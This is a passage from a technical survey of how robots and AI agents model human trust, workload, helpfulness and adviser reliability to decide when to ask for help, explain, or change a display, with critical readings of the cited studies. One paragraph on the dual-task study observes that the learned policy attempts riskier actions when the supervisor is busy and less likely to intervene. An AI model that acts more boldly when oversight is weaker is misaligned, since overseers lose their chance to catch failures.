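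Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude from the positive effects that asking for help can repair and increase trust. In their equation, however, a request raises trust only when trust is below $0.52/0.08=6.5$ for a hard item, or below about 3.3 for an easy one. The average rating after a request on a hard item was 6.98, so most requests probably maintained trust instead of raising it.

The other hidden variable is engagement, $G$, the attention the person gives to the tracking task. It runs from 0 to 10 and is close to a tenth of the tracking score, so the robot can measure it well. The robot can hardly influence it, because the robot's choice changes it by only about 0.2 points and only 19% of it carries over to the next item. The ball's speed changes it by 0.5 to 0.9 points, and the random variation has a standard deviation of 1.2.

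Trust and engagement together determine the chance that the supervisor lets an attempt run. With the same S-shaped function as in the table-clearing model,

$$P(\text{rely}\mid\text{hard})=S(0.20\,T+0.40\,G-2.7)$$

$$P(\text{rely}\mid\text{easy})=S(0.09\,T+0.08\,G+3.6)$$

On easy items, people rely on the robot at least 97% of the time, whatever their state. On hard items, a one-point change in engagement matters twice as much as a one-point change in trust.

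| Reliance on a hard attempt | Engagement 5 | Engagement 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust 3 | 48% | 75% |
| Trust 7 | 67% | 87% |

People absorbed in tracking the ball have less attention left for the robot. This may also be why participants interrupted less often than in the single-task pilot (9.5% compared with 17.3%). Reliance and takeovers are therefore weaker evidence of how much a person trusts the robot when that person is busy. At an engagement of 8, a takeover on a hard item is about twice as likely at a trust level of 3 as at 7. By contrast, in the two-level model of the single-task study, wary supervisors took over more than nine times as often as trusting ones.

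### Planning with continuous trust and engagement

With two trust levels, the belief was a single number, and a computer could divide its range into a grid. If trust and engagement each took eleven values, there would be 121 hidden states, and a belief would consist of 120 independent numbers, too many for a fine grid to be practical. The linear equations avoid the grid and need only one effect for each kind of event. The problem is still a POMDP in principle, but the researchers track the hidden state and choose actions by different methods.

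A particle filter tracks trust and engagement using a large collection of guesses, each a pair of values for the two. After each item, the filter weights every guess by how well it predicted the supervisor's action and tracking score. It then redraws the collection so that guesses with high weights appear more often, and moves each one forward using the equations plus random noise. The Kalman filter, the usual choice for linear models, does not suit this problem because whether the supervisor relies on the robot or takes over is a yes-or-no observation. During the test, the robot used only behaviour and tracking scores, not trust ratings.

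The robot chooses each action using model predictive control. Before each item, it predicts how average trust and engagement would develop over five trials and finds the sequence of choices with the highest expected score. It carries out only the first choice, then repeats the calculation with new estimates. This takes much less computation than solving a POMDP, but the plan treats the current estimates as certain, so it assigns no value to learning how trusting the person is. The plan also gives each later item a single probability of an attempt, whether that item turns out to be easy or hard.

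Under the resulting policy, the robot never asks for help with easy items. On a hard item, it asks whenever engagement is below 5. Above that level, it asks only if trust is below a threshold, which falls as engagement rises.

As in the single-task study, most of this follows from the present item alone. The scores and the robot's success rate on hard items are unchanged, so the chance of reliance must again exceed 80%, which requires

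$$0.20\,T+0.40\,G>4.09$$

At an engagement of 8, trust has to be above 4.4 for the robot not to ask. At an engagement of 5, the threshold rises to 10.4, which is off the scale, so the robot always asks. An engagement of 5 corresponds to a tracking score of about 50%, far below the averages of 82% at normal speed and 89% at slow speed. Scores fell below 75% whenever participants interrupted the robot, so very low engagement will often result from a recent takeover.

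When the ball moves at normal speed, the policy's trust threshold is lower after a bad experience, so the robot asks for help less often. Mangalindan and Srivastava explain the difference as the robot asking in order to repair trust, but that would require a higher threshold. A likelier cause is that this is the only combination in which they estimate that attempts keep engagement up better than requests do. By a rough count, the estimate for requests in that situation is based on about ten trials.

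Five people then tested the policy, each supervising 15 easy and 15 hard items with it and the same number with a robot that attempted every item. The median score was 65.75 with the policy and 57 without it, and the total number of interruptions was 16 compared with 23. A failure instead of a success lowers the score by 7 points, so the 8.75-point gap between the medians is little more than the effect of one unlucky attempt. Some of the drop in interruptions is also automatic, because the robot made fewer attempts that people could interrupt.

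The policy attempts more hard items when the supervisor is busy, because a busy supervisor is less likely to interfere. This is sensible if the supervisor's takeovers are mostly unnecessary, as they are in the model, where every allowed attempt has the same 75% chance of success. But if an attentive supervisor can tell which attempts are about to fail, the robot will take more risks when the supervisor is less likely to prevent a failure.

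### Asking only when help is likely to work

In the dual-task model, a request earns the same reward whether or not the supervisor is busy. The robot stops and waits, so the person can finish tracking before helping, and there is no penalty for the delay. Jiang and colleagues studied a setting where stopping is a disadvantage. A four-legged Spot robot explored an outdoor area for ten minutes at a time, and twenty people supervised it while checking a stream of images in which the robot had detected objects.

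The system used 134 simulated missions to learn when to ask for help. It also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make if a person set a new waypoint. Trust is not one of the model's hidden variables.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
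| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy explored significantly more ground with fewer alerts and less workload, but trust did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = 0.33). Better-timed requests can evidently improve the work without detectably changing how much people trust the robot. The reward had no term for the operator's effort. An alert that led to progress earned between 6 and 11 points, compared with 1 for a step of progress without help, while an intervention that achieved nothing lost a point. This discouraged useless alerts but gave the system no incentive to reduce the operator's workload by sending fewer useful ones.

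### Planning whom to ask and where

A robot without a dedicated supervisor has to find someone to help it. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) considers a robot that moves through an office building and may lose track of where it is. People in the offices can tell the robot where it is but do not direct it. The hidden state is the robot's position, and a person's answer is an observation of that position, like a sensor reading.

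The model, called a human observation provider POMDP, adds three numbers for each location $s$ to describe the person there. Availability, $\alpha_s$, is the probability that they answer. Accuracy, $\eta_s$, is the probability that an answer is correct, so a request brings a correct answer with probability $\alpha_s\eta_s$. The third number is the penalty for asking, which the robot incurs only if the person answers. The same person will give the same answer if asked again, so repeating a question does not help as repeating a noisy measurement would.

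Their small test problem shows why the robot should plan its route and its questions together. The robot heads for one of two people but ends up beside the other a quarter of the time, and it can't tell which person it has reached. It can then ask where it is, losing 1 point if it gets an answer, before choosing a final move that scores 10 points if right and −10 if wrong. One person answers 70% of the time and the other 40%. Assuming answers are always correct, the average scores are as follows.

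| | Heads for the 70% person | Heads for the 40% person |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives where it intended (75%) | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| Arrives at the other person (25%) | −2.4 | 3.3 |
| Overall | 6.4 | 8.0 |

If nobody answers, the robot's best guess is that it has arrived where it intended. An unanswered question therefore does harm only when the robot has ended up somewhere else, so the more responsive person is most useful there. A robot that simply headed for whoever was most likely to answer would take the worse route.

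Rosenthal and colleagues gathered data on availability from 78 offices in their own building and computed a policy for a section with 37 of them. The computed route is longer than necessary because it passes more people who are likely to be in. They expect this to increase the number of successful trips, but they don't report a comparison of actual journeys.

The robot can learn availability as it works. After its $t$-th round, it updates the estimate for every place where it might have been:

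$$\hat\alpha_s\leftarrow\Big(1-\frac{b(s)}{t}\Big)\hat\alpha_s+\frac{b(s)}{t}\,y$$

Here $b(s)$ is the robot's belief that it was at $s$, and $y$ is 1 if someone answered and 0 if not. The robot learns accuracy in a similar way, and recomputes its policy only when a statistical test finds that the estimates have changed significantly. In a simulation of the two-person problem, the estimates started at zero and reached 67% and 41% after 5,000 rounds. However, when the robot is unsure of its position, it attributes silence partly to each of several people, so someone who always answers may still get a lower estimate.

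Having to learn also lowers the robot's reward. Over 10,000 rounds, this method averaged a reward of 3.0, compared with 5.6 for a robot that knew the true values from the start. A robot that always followed its current best policy, without experimenting, averaged 4.7, but its results depended heavily on which route it happened to choose first. For that reason, Rosenthal and colleagues still prefer their method.

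### Waiting for an answer

Some help is only useful in one place. A robot without arms may need someone to press a lift button when nobody is at the lift. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, have the robot weigh waiting there against going to an office to fetch someone. They base the costs on a survey of how far people would walk, how often they would help and when they would accept an interruption.

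Software agents face the same choice when the person who gave them a task is away. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that lack some piece of information, such as a delivery deadline. An agent can search old records for it or ask the person, who is free in each period with probability $a$. The model separates costs that other models combine, with one each for notifying the person ($\kappa$), the time they spend answering ($\eta$, not the accuracy above), each period of delay ($w$) and each search ($c$).

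Suppose an agent has sent its question and has nothing else to do. While the person is away, it should keep searching as long as

$$q\left(\eta+\frac{w}{a}\right)>c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the next search succeeds. The bracket is what a successful search would save, namely the person's time and an average wait of $1/a$ periods. Each failure lowers $q$, because it makes it more likely that the records do not contain the answer. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent asks at once if a notification costs 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if it costs 8.

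An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, because searching takes time away from that work, while waiting for an answer does not. In another example, the probability that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent is given one more unit of work, even though it follows the best policy in both cases. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent decides when to ask.

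When several agents share one person, which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting. If there are only two tasks, an urgent one whose answer is probably in the records and a less urgent one whose answer probably isn't, the person should deal with the urgent one first. If a third task needs an answer that only the person can give, the less urgent of the first two should go first, because a search will probably settle the urgent one and leave the person free for the third. Wang and colleagues approximate the best order by solving the problem for every pair of tasks. On 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the resulting objective value was on average within 0.07% of the optimum.

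Their separate penalty for notifications also exposes a weakness in the office robot's model, which applies no penalty when nobody answers. Rosenthal and colleagues assume that people who ignored a request were not disturbed by it, and acknowledge that this lets the robot take more chances on whom it asks. But someone who hears a robot at the door and ignores it has still been interrupted.

### Whether people agree to help

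Availability also lumps together people who are too busy at the moment and people who never want to help robots. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) separate the two in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*. In their online game, people walked around a virtual office doing computer maintenance against the clock, and a mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. Across 1,260 requests to 140 people, participants led the robot to the right room 29% of the time, clicked "can't help" 21% of the time and ignored it 45% of the time.

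The fitted probability that a person helps is

$$P(\text{help})=S(h-0.05-5.90\,b-8.60\,b\,f)$$

where $h$ is the person's hidden helpfulness, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2.4. Busyness, $b$, is the shortest possible time to reach the next job divided by the time available. The last variable, $f$, is the fraction of the past five meetings at which the robot asked for help. The formula gives these probabilities for an average person and for someone one standard deviation more helpful:

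| Situation | Average person | More helpful person |
|---|---|---|
| Free time | 49% | 92% |
| Moderately busy, asked at 1 in 5 meetings | 24% | 78% |
| Moderately busy, asked every time | 11% | 58% |
| Very busy, asked at 1 in 5 meetings | 7% | 46% |
| Very busy, asked every time | 1% | 8% |

Frequent requests make people less willing to help when they are busy, but not when they are free. Each request therefore makes the same person less likely to help later if they are busy then.

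The researchers put this model into a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a POMDP in which the only hidden quantity is a fixed parameter, here the person's helpfulness $h$. The robot starts with a belief about $h$ based on the data and updates it after every response. Since the model mispredicted 22% of people's choices, the update allows for unexplained behaviour, so that the robot does not immediately conclude from one refusal that someone is unhelpful.

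Reaching the right room earns 1 point and each request subtracts 0.2. Without help, the robot picks one of 31 rooms at random. If only the present meeting mattered, the robot should ask when the chance of getting help is above about 21%. An average person who is moderately busy is likely enough to help if the robot has rarely asked before, but not if it asks every time. The planner may also have the robot ask someone whose chance of helping is below 21%, to find out how helpful they are.

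In a second experiment, 100 people each met two robots. One used the full model, and the other used a version that left out either individual differences or the person's situation.

| Average over 20 meetings | Full model | Situation only | Individual only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2.74 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Correct rooms reached | 4.29 | 3.80 | 3.88 |
| Requests | 7.76 | 9.64 | 10.40 |
| Requests refused or ignored | 3.93 | 6.38 | 6.92 |

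The reward was 1.5 times as high with the full model, and both comparisons are statistically significant. The size of the gain depends on the penalty for each request. If the robots had behaved as they did but requests had carried no penalty, the full model's reward would have been only about 1.1 times as high. The reduction in unwelcome requests is the more robust result, and participants noticed it. One remarked that the robot stayed away after being told no.

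The experiment took place online with one person in the office at a time, so the results may not hold in a real building. Nanavati and colleagues also warn that a robot that seeks out helpful people will burden them most. Other research has found that women tend to help more, or that people expect them to, so more of the burden could fall on women. Penalizing the robot more for repeated requests to the same person would spread the work.

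A person's willingness to help may also depend on what the robot says. In an example from *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a robot's estimate of the probability that a person will help falls to 5% after two refusals. The robot then explains that it cannot use scissors, the person accepts the next two requests, and the estimate rises to 80%. Two acceptances would have raised the estimate even without the explanation, so we can't tell from the example how much the explanation contributed.

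### When the machine judges its adviser

A helper who is present and willing can still be wrong. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that infers a human operator's condition from the results of their work. In the main example, a drone takes photographs under human or automatic control. An alert human takes a good photo 90% of the time, a tired one 30%, and the automatic controller 60%. The system cannot observe tiredness, so it maintains a belief about it, as the shelf robot does about trust.

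For the next photo alone, the human is the better choice if the probability that they are alert is above one half. Suppose the system puts this probability at 80% and the human takes a bad photo. The updated probability is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.7\times0.2}\approx0.36$$

so control should pass to the automatic system. In this example people never recover from tiredness, and the system learns nothing about them while the automatic controller is working, so a system that considered only the next photo would never hand control back. In simulations, the drone used less fuel on average with this method than with one that assumed the human tires after a fixed number of steps. Switching to the human carries no charge of its own, since the reward counts only fuel.

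Advice from other software raises the same question. Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, describe a language model that estimates how reliable its advisers are, which in the experiments are other language models. It uses their advice when $T$, the estimated reliability of the best adviser, is at least

$$T^*=\frac{\delta}{\rho+\delta-\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is now the model's chance of being right on its own, $\rho$ its chance of being right with good advice, and $\delta$ the amount by which bad advice lowers its accuracy. For example, if good advice makes the model right 90% of the time and bad advice costs it 20 percentage points, a model that is right 60% of the time alone needs an adviser with an estimated reliability of 40%. One that is right 80% of the time needs 67%.

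On the harder tasks, the language model Qwen3-14B answered 66.5% of questions correctly on its own. When nearly all the advice was misleading, its accuracy fell to 50.6% if it always saw the advice, but was 68.6% under this rule. The rule includes no penalty for asking. Its reliability estimate depends partly on the advisers' answers, so they must answer before the model decides whether to use their advice. That may be acceptable when the advisers are programs, but a person whose advice went unused would have wasted the effort.

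*Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) includes a penalty for requesting advice. The title refers to the machine's trust in its adviser. The paper adds the adviser's quality, $\lambda$, to the hidden state and assumes that the adviser recommends action $\sigma$ in state $s$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda Q(s,\sigma)}$, where $Q$ is the action's value. At $\lambda=0$ the advice is random. At $\lambda=1$, an adviser choosing between actions worth 5, 4 and 3 recommends them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The machine uses each recommendation to update its belief about both the situation and the adviser.

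The machine obtains advice through a separate "ask" action. To limit its use, the designer can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each request, or cap the number of requests and add a visible counter to the state, so that the machine has to save them for when they matter most. Neither the penalty nor the cap depends on how busy the adviser is or how often the machine has already asked, although Asmar and Kochenderfer recognise that too many requests can burden people and make their advice worse.

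The tests of the method were simulations in which software gave the advice. In a pursuit game where each request used up a turn, a machine that learned how good its adviser was soon stopped asking one that gave random advice, and averaged 0.33 requests per round. A machine that assumed the adviser was good averaged 21.6 requests and scored much worse (−15.0 compared with −11.3). A version that allowed for changes in the adviser's quality averaged 5.75 requests, because it kept becoming less certain about how good the adviser was.

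In another task, the machine searched for valuable rocks and lost 1 point each time it asked for advice. When paired with the best adviser, a machine that assumed its adviser was good asked 2.65 times per round and scored 11.8, compared with 10.2 without advice. The learning machine never asked, even when its adviser was excellent. Given its initial belief about the adviser, it judged that asking wasn't worth the penalty, and it could correct that belief only by asking. A designer can avoid this by removing the penalty for the first few requests or by starting the machine with a more favourable belief about the adviser.

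## Deciding when to explain and how much to show

Designers can treat an explanation as they treat a request for help, as an action that takes up some of the person's time and attention. Suppose a decision aid has made a recommendation, and let $G$ be the average gain if the person follows it instead of their own plan. The person follows it with probability $p_0(b)$ without an explanation and $p_1(b)$ with one, where $b$ is the belief that trust is high. If only the present decision matters, an explanation with cost $c$ is worth giving when

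$$\big[p_1(b)-p_0(b)\big]\,G>c$$

Suppose an explanation raises compliance from 50% to 75% among wary people and from 95% to 97% among trusting ones. If $G$ is 10 and $c$ is 1, the system should explain whenever $b$ is below about 0.65. If $G$ is only 3, it should never explain, because even with a wary person the average gain is 0.75, which is less than $c$.

This inequality leaves out an explanation's effect on later decisions, which a POMDP can include through the trust dynamics. It also treats an explanation purely as persuasion, although some explanations are useful because they help a person notice and reject a wrong recommendation.

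### Interrupting a scripted dialogue

Many commercial dialogue systems follow a script in which each user response leads to a fixed next step. *Probabilistic Human-Computer Trust Handling* (Nothdurft, Richter and Minker, 2014) keeps such a script for the task and uses a POMDP only to decide when to interrupt it with an explanation.

The hidden state consists of the five components of trust in Madsen and Gregor's model: the user's understanding of the system, their view of its technical competence, their view of its reliability, their faith in it and their attachment to it. If each component is either intact or damaged, there are 32 hidden states. The system observes what the user enters and how long each step takes. It can give five kinds of explanation or take an ordinary dialogue step, such as asking a question or giving an instruction. The reward includes penalties for damaged trust and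 for acting, so that the system explains only when trust is at risk.

Suppose the system is helping someone connect a home cinema, and the next scripted step is an instruction to connect the amplifier to the receiver. The user has just taken unusually long over a screen, so the system estimates that their understanding and their view of its reliability have probably suffered. The decision tree that a planner has already built from the POMDP now recommends explaining how the system reached its answer. Because the script calls for an instruction instead, the system postpones that step and shows the explanation. If the user clicks "okay" after about their usual reading time, the system infers that the explanation probably worked. The script resumes once the tree recommends an instruction.

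The POMDP stays manageable because it includes only the type of each scripted step, not its content. As a result, it represents an instruction to plug in a cable the same way as one that could damage the amplifier, and the timing of explanations cannot reflect what is at stake. This amounts to giving every instruction the same $G$ in the inequality above. Nothdurft and colleagues also wrote the transition probabilities by hand instead of estimating them from data. For example, they assumed that understanding will probably be high after an explanation of how the system works.

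They did collect data on whether explanations help, in a web study where participants organised four parties by ordering food and drink. The first two rounds went smoothly. In the last two, the system changed people's orders without warning, for example because some guests had cancelled. One group received no explanation, another received a justification that gave the reason for the change, and a third received a transparency explanation that also described how the system had learned of the cancellations.

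| | No explanation | Justification | Transparency explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit during the last two rounds | 47% | 33% | 35% |
| Fall in perceived understandability (scale of 1 to 5) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Fall in perceived reliability (scale of 1 to 5) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Of the 139 people who started, 98 completed the second round and 59 finished the study. Students who quit gave up a five-euro voucher. The degrees of freedom in the published tests imply that 15 people finished without explanations, 23 with justifications and 21 with transparency explanations. With groups of this size, the gap in quitting rates of about 13 percentage points is uncertain, with a standard error of about 11 points.

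The questionnaire provides better evidence. Transparency explanations clearly reduced the fall in understandability (p of about 0.001). For justifications, the paper gives a p-value of 0.045, but its printed t-value corresponds to one just over 0.05. These results come only from people who stayed to the end. More people quit when they received no explanation, and the most annoyed were probably among them, so the true effect on trust may be larger.

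The study therefore supports explaining unexpected changes, but it did not test the POMDP's timing, because the experimenters fixed in advance when the explanations would appear. Nothdurft and colleagues planned to compare their combined system with ordinary dialogue systems in future work. To isolate the effect of timing, an experiment would also need a group that received the same number of explanations at other moments.

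### Choosing how much a display shows

A system can also vary how much information it shows with each recommendation. Akash and colleagues studied this in an online game in which people searched 15 buildings per mission as fast as possible. Before each building, a robot reported whether it had detected gunmen and recommended light or heavy armour. Searching a building took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy. Anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds to injury. Half the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time, though participants did not know this.

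The low-transparency display showed only the robot's report and its recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar with the sensor reading, and high transparency also included seven thermal images from inside the building, so people could judge for themselves.

The average time lost at each building, leaving out the time taken to decide, shows what the images could be worth:

| Robot recommends | Person follows the advice | Person does the opposite | Person knows the truth |
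|---|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 9.0 s | 7.0 s | 4.2 s |
| Heavy armour | 7.0 s | 17.0 s | 5.8 s |

If people know only the robot's recommendation, they should wear heavy armour every time. When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen, and light armour is worth the risk only when that chance is below 20%. Following the recommendation to wear light armour is therefore overtrust, even though it is usually correct.

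The images can save up to 4.8 seconds for someone who would otherwise follow light-armour advice, but only 1.2 seconds for someone who would follow heavy-armour advice. In the fitted workload model, people take 0.7 seconds to respond on average when workload is low and 3.0 seconds when it is high. If the images raise someone's workload from low to high, they add about 2.3 seconds, so they are then worth showing only to someone who would otherwise follow light-armour advice.

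More information can also hurt in other ways. Akash and colleagues cite research showing that too much detail can distract people from what is critical. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, a 2025 review, describes a study of 60 people in which meaningless explanations made it harder to perceive how well a system was performing.

### The trust-workload POMDP

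Akash and colleagues' model has two hidden variables, trust and workload, each either low or high. At each building, both can change in response to the recommendation, whether the robot's previous recommendation was right, and the level of transparency, which is the only one of the three that the system controls. The system infers trust from compliance, and workload from response time. A response faster than about 1.2 seconds suggests low workload.

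To limit the number of probabilities, the model assumes that trust and workload do not affect each other. At the start of a mission, the estimated chance is 87% for high trust and 69% for high workload, which is plausible for people still getting used to a new task.

The estimated effects of transparency depend on the person's current trust and workload. In most situations, high trust is most likely to drop under high transparency, and low trust is least likely to rise under low transparency. When workload is low, showing more information usually makes it more likely to become high. When workload is already high, medium transparency is better than low transparency at reducing it, perhaps because people struggle to decide from a bare recommendation. Akash, Polson and colleagues (2019), in the first part of *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback*, found a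 similar pattern for trust in an earlier version of the task, but in that version high transparency always tended to increase workload.

In the fitted model, people with high trust follow the recommendation 98% of the time and people with low trust reject it more than 99% of the time. If the estimated probability of high trust starts at 50%, one act of compliance raises it to 99.7% and one refusal lowers it to 2%. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on what the person did at the latest building. Someone who sees from the thermal images that the robot has made a mistake and overrules it will count as having low trust.

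This affects how the model values information. It calculates the expected time lost from the chance that the person complies and the robot's average accuracy, and neither depends directly on transparency. The model has no equivalent of the last column of the table above, where the person knows the truth. In the model, thermal images can improve the result only by making people more likely to reject all light-armour advice or accept all heavy-armour advice, not by helping them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

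Signal detection theory can represent this missing benefit because it treats a person's ability to tell danger from safety separately from their general readiness to assume danger. In *Simulation Evidence of Trust Calibration*, Herse, Vitale and Williams combine the theory with a POMDP that adapts an agent's features, though their evidence comes from simulation.

### Three policies for the display

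The reward combines the time lost through decisions, $R_T$, with the response time, $R_W$, both counted as negative seconds:

$$R=\zeta R_T+(1-\zeta)R_W$$

Akash and colleagues computed a policy for each of three weights.

| Weight, $\zeta$ | One second lost through a decision counts as much as | Resulting display |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 second of response time | Mostly medium, sometimes low, never high |
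| 0.91 | 10 seconds of response time | High when trust is very probably high |
| 0.95 | 19 seconds of response time | High more often |

A weight of 0.50 counts every second equally, so the reward matches the participants' instructions to finish quickly. The higher weights make sense if the injuries in the game stand for something worse than a 20-second delay.

The choice of transparency also depends on the robot's advice. When the robot recommends light armour, the policy with a weight of 0.50 switches to medium transparency if trust and workload are both probably high, to guard against overtrust. When it recommends heavy armour, the policy uses medium transparency if trust is probably low, to encourage compliance. The heavy-armour case fits the table, where rejecting that advice loses an average of 10 seconds.

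To choose the display, the system uses an approximation called Q-MDP. It first computes the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action as if it could always observe the person's state $s$, and then averages these values over its belief:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

This is much faster than solving the full POMDP, but it assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. The system therefore never chooses a display to learn about the person. That matters little for learning about trust in this model, because compliance reveals trust almost completely whatever the system displays.

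### Adaptive displays against fixed ones

Two further experiments tested the policies. In one, 100 people each completed three missions: one with fixed high transparency, one with the policy weighted 0.50 and one with the policy weighted 0.95. In the other, 97 people used fixed medium transparency, fixed high transparency and the policy weighted 0.91.

Fixed high transparency led to the best decisions but slow responses. The adaptive policies fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures, and a higher weight brought them closer to fixed high transparency. The policy weighted 0.91 led to better decisions but slower responses than fixed medium transparency. The differences among displays were highly significant overall, but that test does not show that adapting to the person is better than choosing one good display.

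An adaptive policy's results could fall between those of two fixed displays simply because it uses some of each. To show that its timing helps, the policy would have to beat a display that switched at random but used each level as often as the policy does. Akash and colleagues also report decision losses and response times separately, although participants were trying to minimise their sum. Comparing the sums would show whether any policy helped people finish faster. The researchers estimated the model from missions with a fixed display, so it does not include any effect of frequent switching.

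An earlier experiment did include random switching. In the second part of *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback*, Akash, Reid and Jain (2019) had 81 people search 14 buildings per mission. Searching took 15 seconds with protective gear and 5 without, and an injury added two minutes. One policy had a reward only for high trust and low workload. Another added large penalties for wrong decisions to that reward, and the penalty for missing a danger was ten times the penalty for wearing gear needlessly.

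Both policies reduced response times, injuries and total mission time compared with random switching. But the mission with random switching always came first, so practice could explain some or all of these gains. The comparison between the two policies is more reliable because their order was random. The policy with penalties for wrong decisions led to significantly fewer injuries than the one that rewarded only trust and low workload, although people responded more slowly.

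The number of correct decisions did not differ significantly between conditions. If people were injured less often but made about as many mistakes, they probably wore the gear needlessly more often. That is a sensible trade, because the robot was right 80% of the time. At that accuracy, entering without gear after an all-clear would take an average of $5+0.2\times120=29$ seconds, compared with 15 seconds in gear. Raising trust in the all-clear would therefore have made the average result worse.

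### Highlighting hazards for a driver

The recommendations in these missions had no effect until the person acted on them, but a partly automated car is already acting, and an overloaded driver may take over too late. *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) adapts the model to cars that steer, accelerate and brake while the driver supervises. The display can draw coloured boxes around other vehicles and pedestrians, and the policy decides when to switch the boxes on.

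Trust and workload can now influence each other over time. The model estimates trust from whether the driver relies on the automation or takes over, and workload from where the driver looks. The automation's reliability depends on how far before the line it stops at a junction. More than 15 metres counts as high, 5 to 15 metres as medium, and anything closer as low.

Sixteen people completed eight drives each in a simulator, but the eye-tracking data were good enough for only ten. The researchers fitted the model to 240 recordings of junctions, from 1,000 starting guesses. In most conditions, trust fell more slowly when the boxes were on, but high workload became more likely. When reliability was high, trust stayed high with or without the boxes.

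The workload result can be interpreted another way. The researchers labelled the state with the more widely spread gaze "high workload". In that state, drivers looked more at pedestrians, pavements and other parts of the scene. An attentive driver would do the same at a crowded crossing, and the display's coloured boxes are meant to attract the eye. Some of the apparent increase in workload may therefore be the display working as intended.

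The policy's reward is 1 point when trust matches reliability (both high or both low), −1 when they are opposites, and 0 when reliability is medium. The policy turns the boxes on whenever reliability is low. At medium reliability without pedestrians, it uses them only if trust and workload are both low. At high reliability without pedestrians, it uses them whenever workload is low. When pedestrians are present, it sometimes uses them even if workload is high.

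The choice to show the boxes at low reliability is puzzling, because in the fitted model they help to keep trust high, while the reward favours low trust in that condition. Akash and colleagues explain that the boxes let drivers make an informed decision, but the reward has no term for that.

The calculation of future rewards may also distort the policy. The model updates 25 times a second, so the discount factor of 0.96 reduces the weight of a reward one second away to about 36%. The calculation also treats the reliability and the scene in each future frame as a new random draw, although both would normally stay the same throughout a junction. High trust then gains about as much in future reliable frames as it loses in unreliable ones, so planning ahead adds little. Nobody has yet tested the policy on drivers, and ten people are too few to establish how drivers in general respond.

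### Justifying advice the person does not expect

A system can also use the advice itself to decide when to explain. *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2023) develops a rule for a treasure hunt in which drones scan a maze with unreliable detectors and recommend a path to a human player. New readings may suddenly change the best path. Under the rule, the system justifies a new recommendation only when it differs enough from what the player expects.

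It measures two kinds of mismatch. The first, $D$, is the difference between the reward the system expects from its recommended path and the reward the player expects from their own. The other, $M$, measures how far the paths themselves differ:

$$M=\sum_{x}\delta^{\,d(x)}$$

The sum covers every square $x$ that lies on exactly one of the two paths. $d(x)$ is the square's distance from the player, and $\delta$ is a number below 1, so nearby differences count more. If $\delta$ is 0.8 and the paths immediately go in opposite directions for four squares each, $M$ is 4.7. If each of those eight squares were five squares further away, $M$ would be 1.5.

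The value of a justification is the largest of three scores:

$$V=\max\{w_1D,\;w_2M,\;w_3D+w_4M\}$$

The designer sets the weights, and the system gives a justification when $V$ exceeds the justification's cost $C$. The third score allows two moderate mismatches to trigger a justification together. The cost depends on the task and on how the system communicates. It accounts for the interruption and for people's tendency to start ignoring frequent messages.

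Although the rule draws on value-of-information theory, it measures surprise instead of the expected improvement in the person's decision. A large change of path may surprise a player who would follow the new path anyway, and then a justification gains little. The measure gives some information about $G$ in the opening inequality, but none about how much the explanation would change compliance.

A policy that tracks trust supplies that missing part, so it could skip the justification for a player who has followed every earlier change and give it to one who usually ignores them. The rule also estimates the player's intended path from the last recommendation they received. This is reasonable for a player who has been following the advice, but likely to be wrong for a wary player who has not.

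Research gives some support to explaining decisions that surprise the user. The 2025 review of explainable AI reports that moderately detailed explanations increased trust when a system's decisions violated people's expectations, but had little effect when the decisions matched them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants often paid little attention to the details of an explanation, especially when the AI agreed with their answer.

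### How people rated and used the justifications

To test the timing, Luebbers and colleagues showed videos of three 21-turn games to ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction. Each video paused whenever a justification could appear, and the students rated how useful one would be at that point.

| Timing | Justifications per game | Average usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
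| Every turn | 21 | 2.34 |
| Every fourth turn | 5 | 2.74 |
| When the mismatch is large | 5 | 4.16 |

The last two rows are the informative comparison because both games had the same number of justifications. They suggest that the rule times justifications better than a fixed schedule does. However, the raters were experts watching someone else's game, so their ratings don't show that the timing improves anyone's decisions.

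A larger experiment with 91 players varied the content of the justifications but used the mismatch rule throughout, so it could not test their timing. Players who saw the expected results of the old and new paths found an average of 8.9 treasures and followed 83% of recommendations, compared with 6.3 treasures and 71% for players who saw no justifications.

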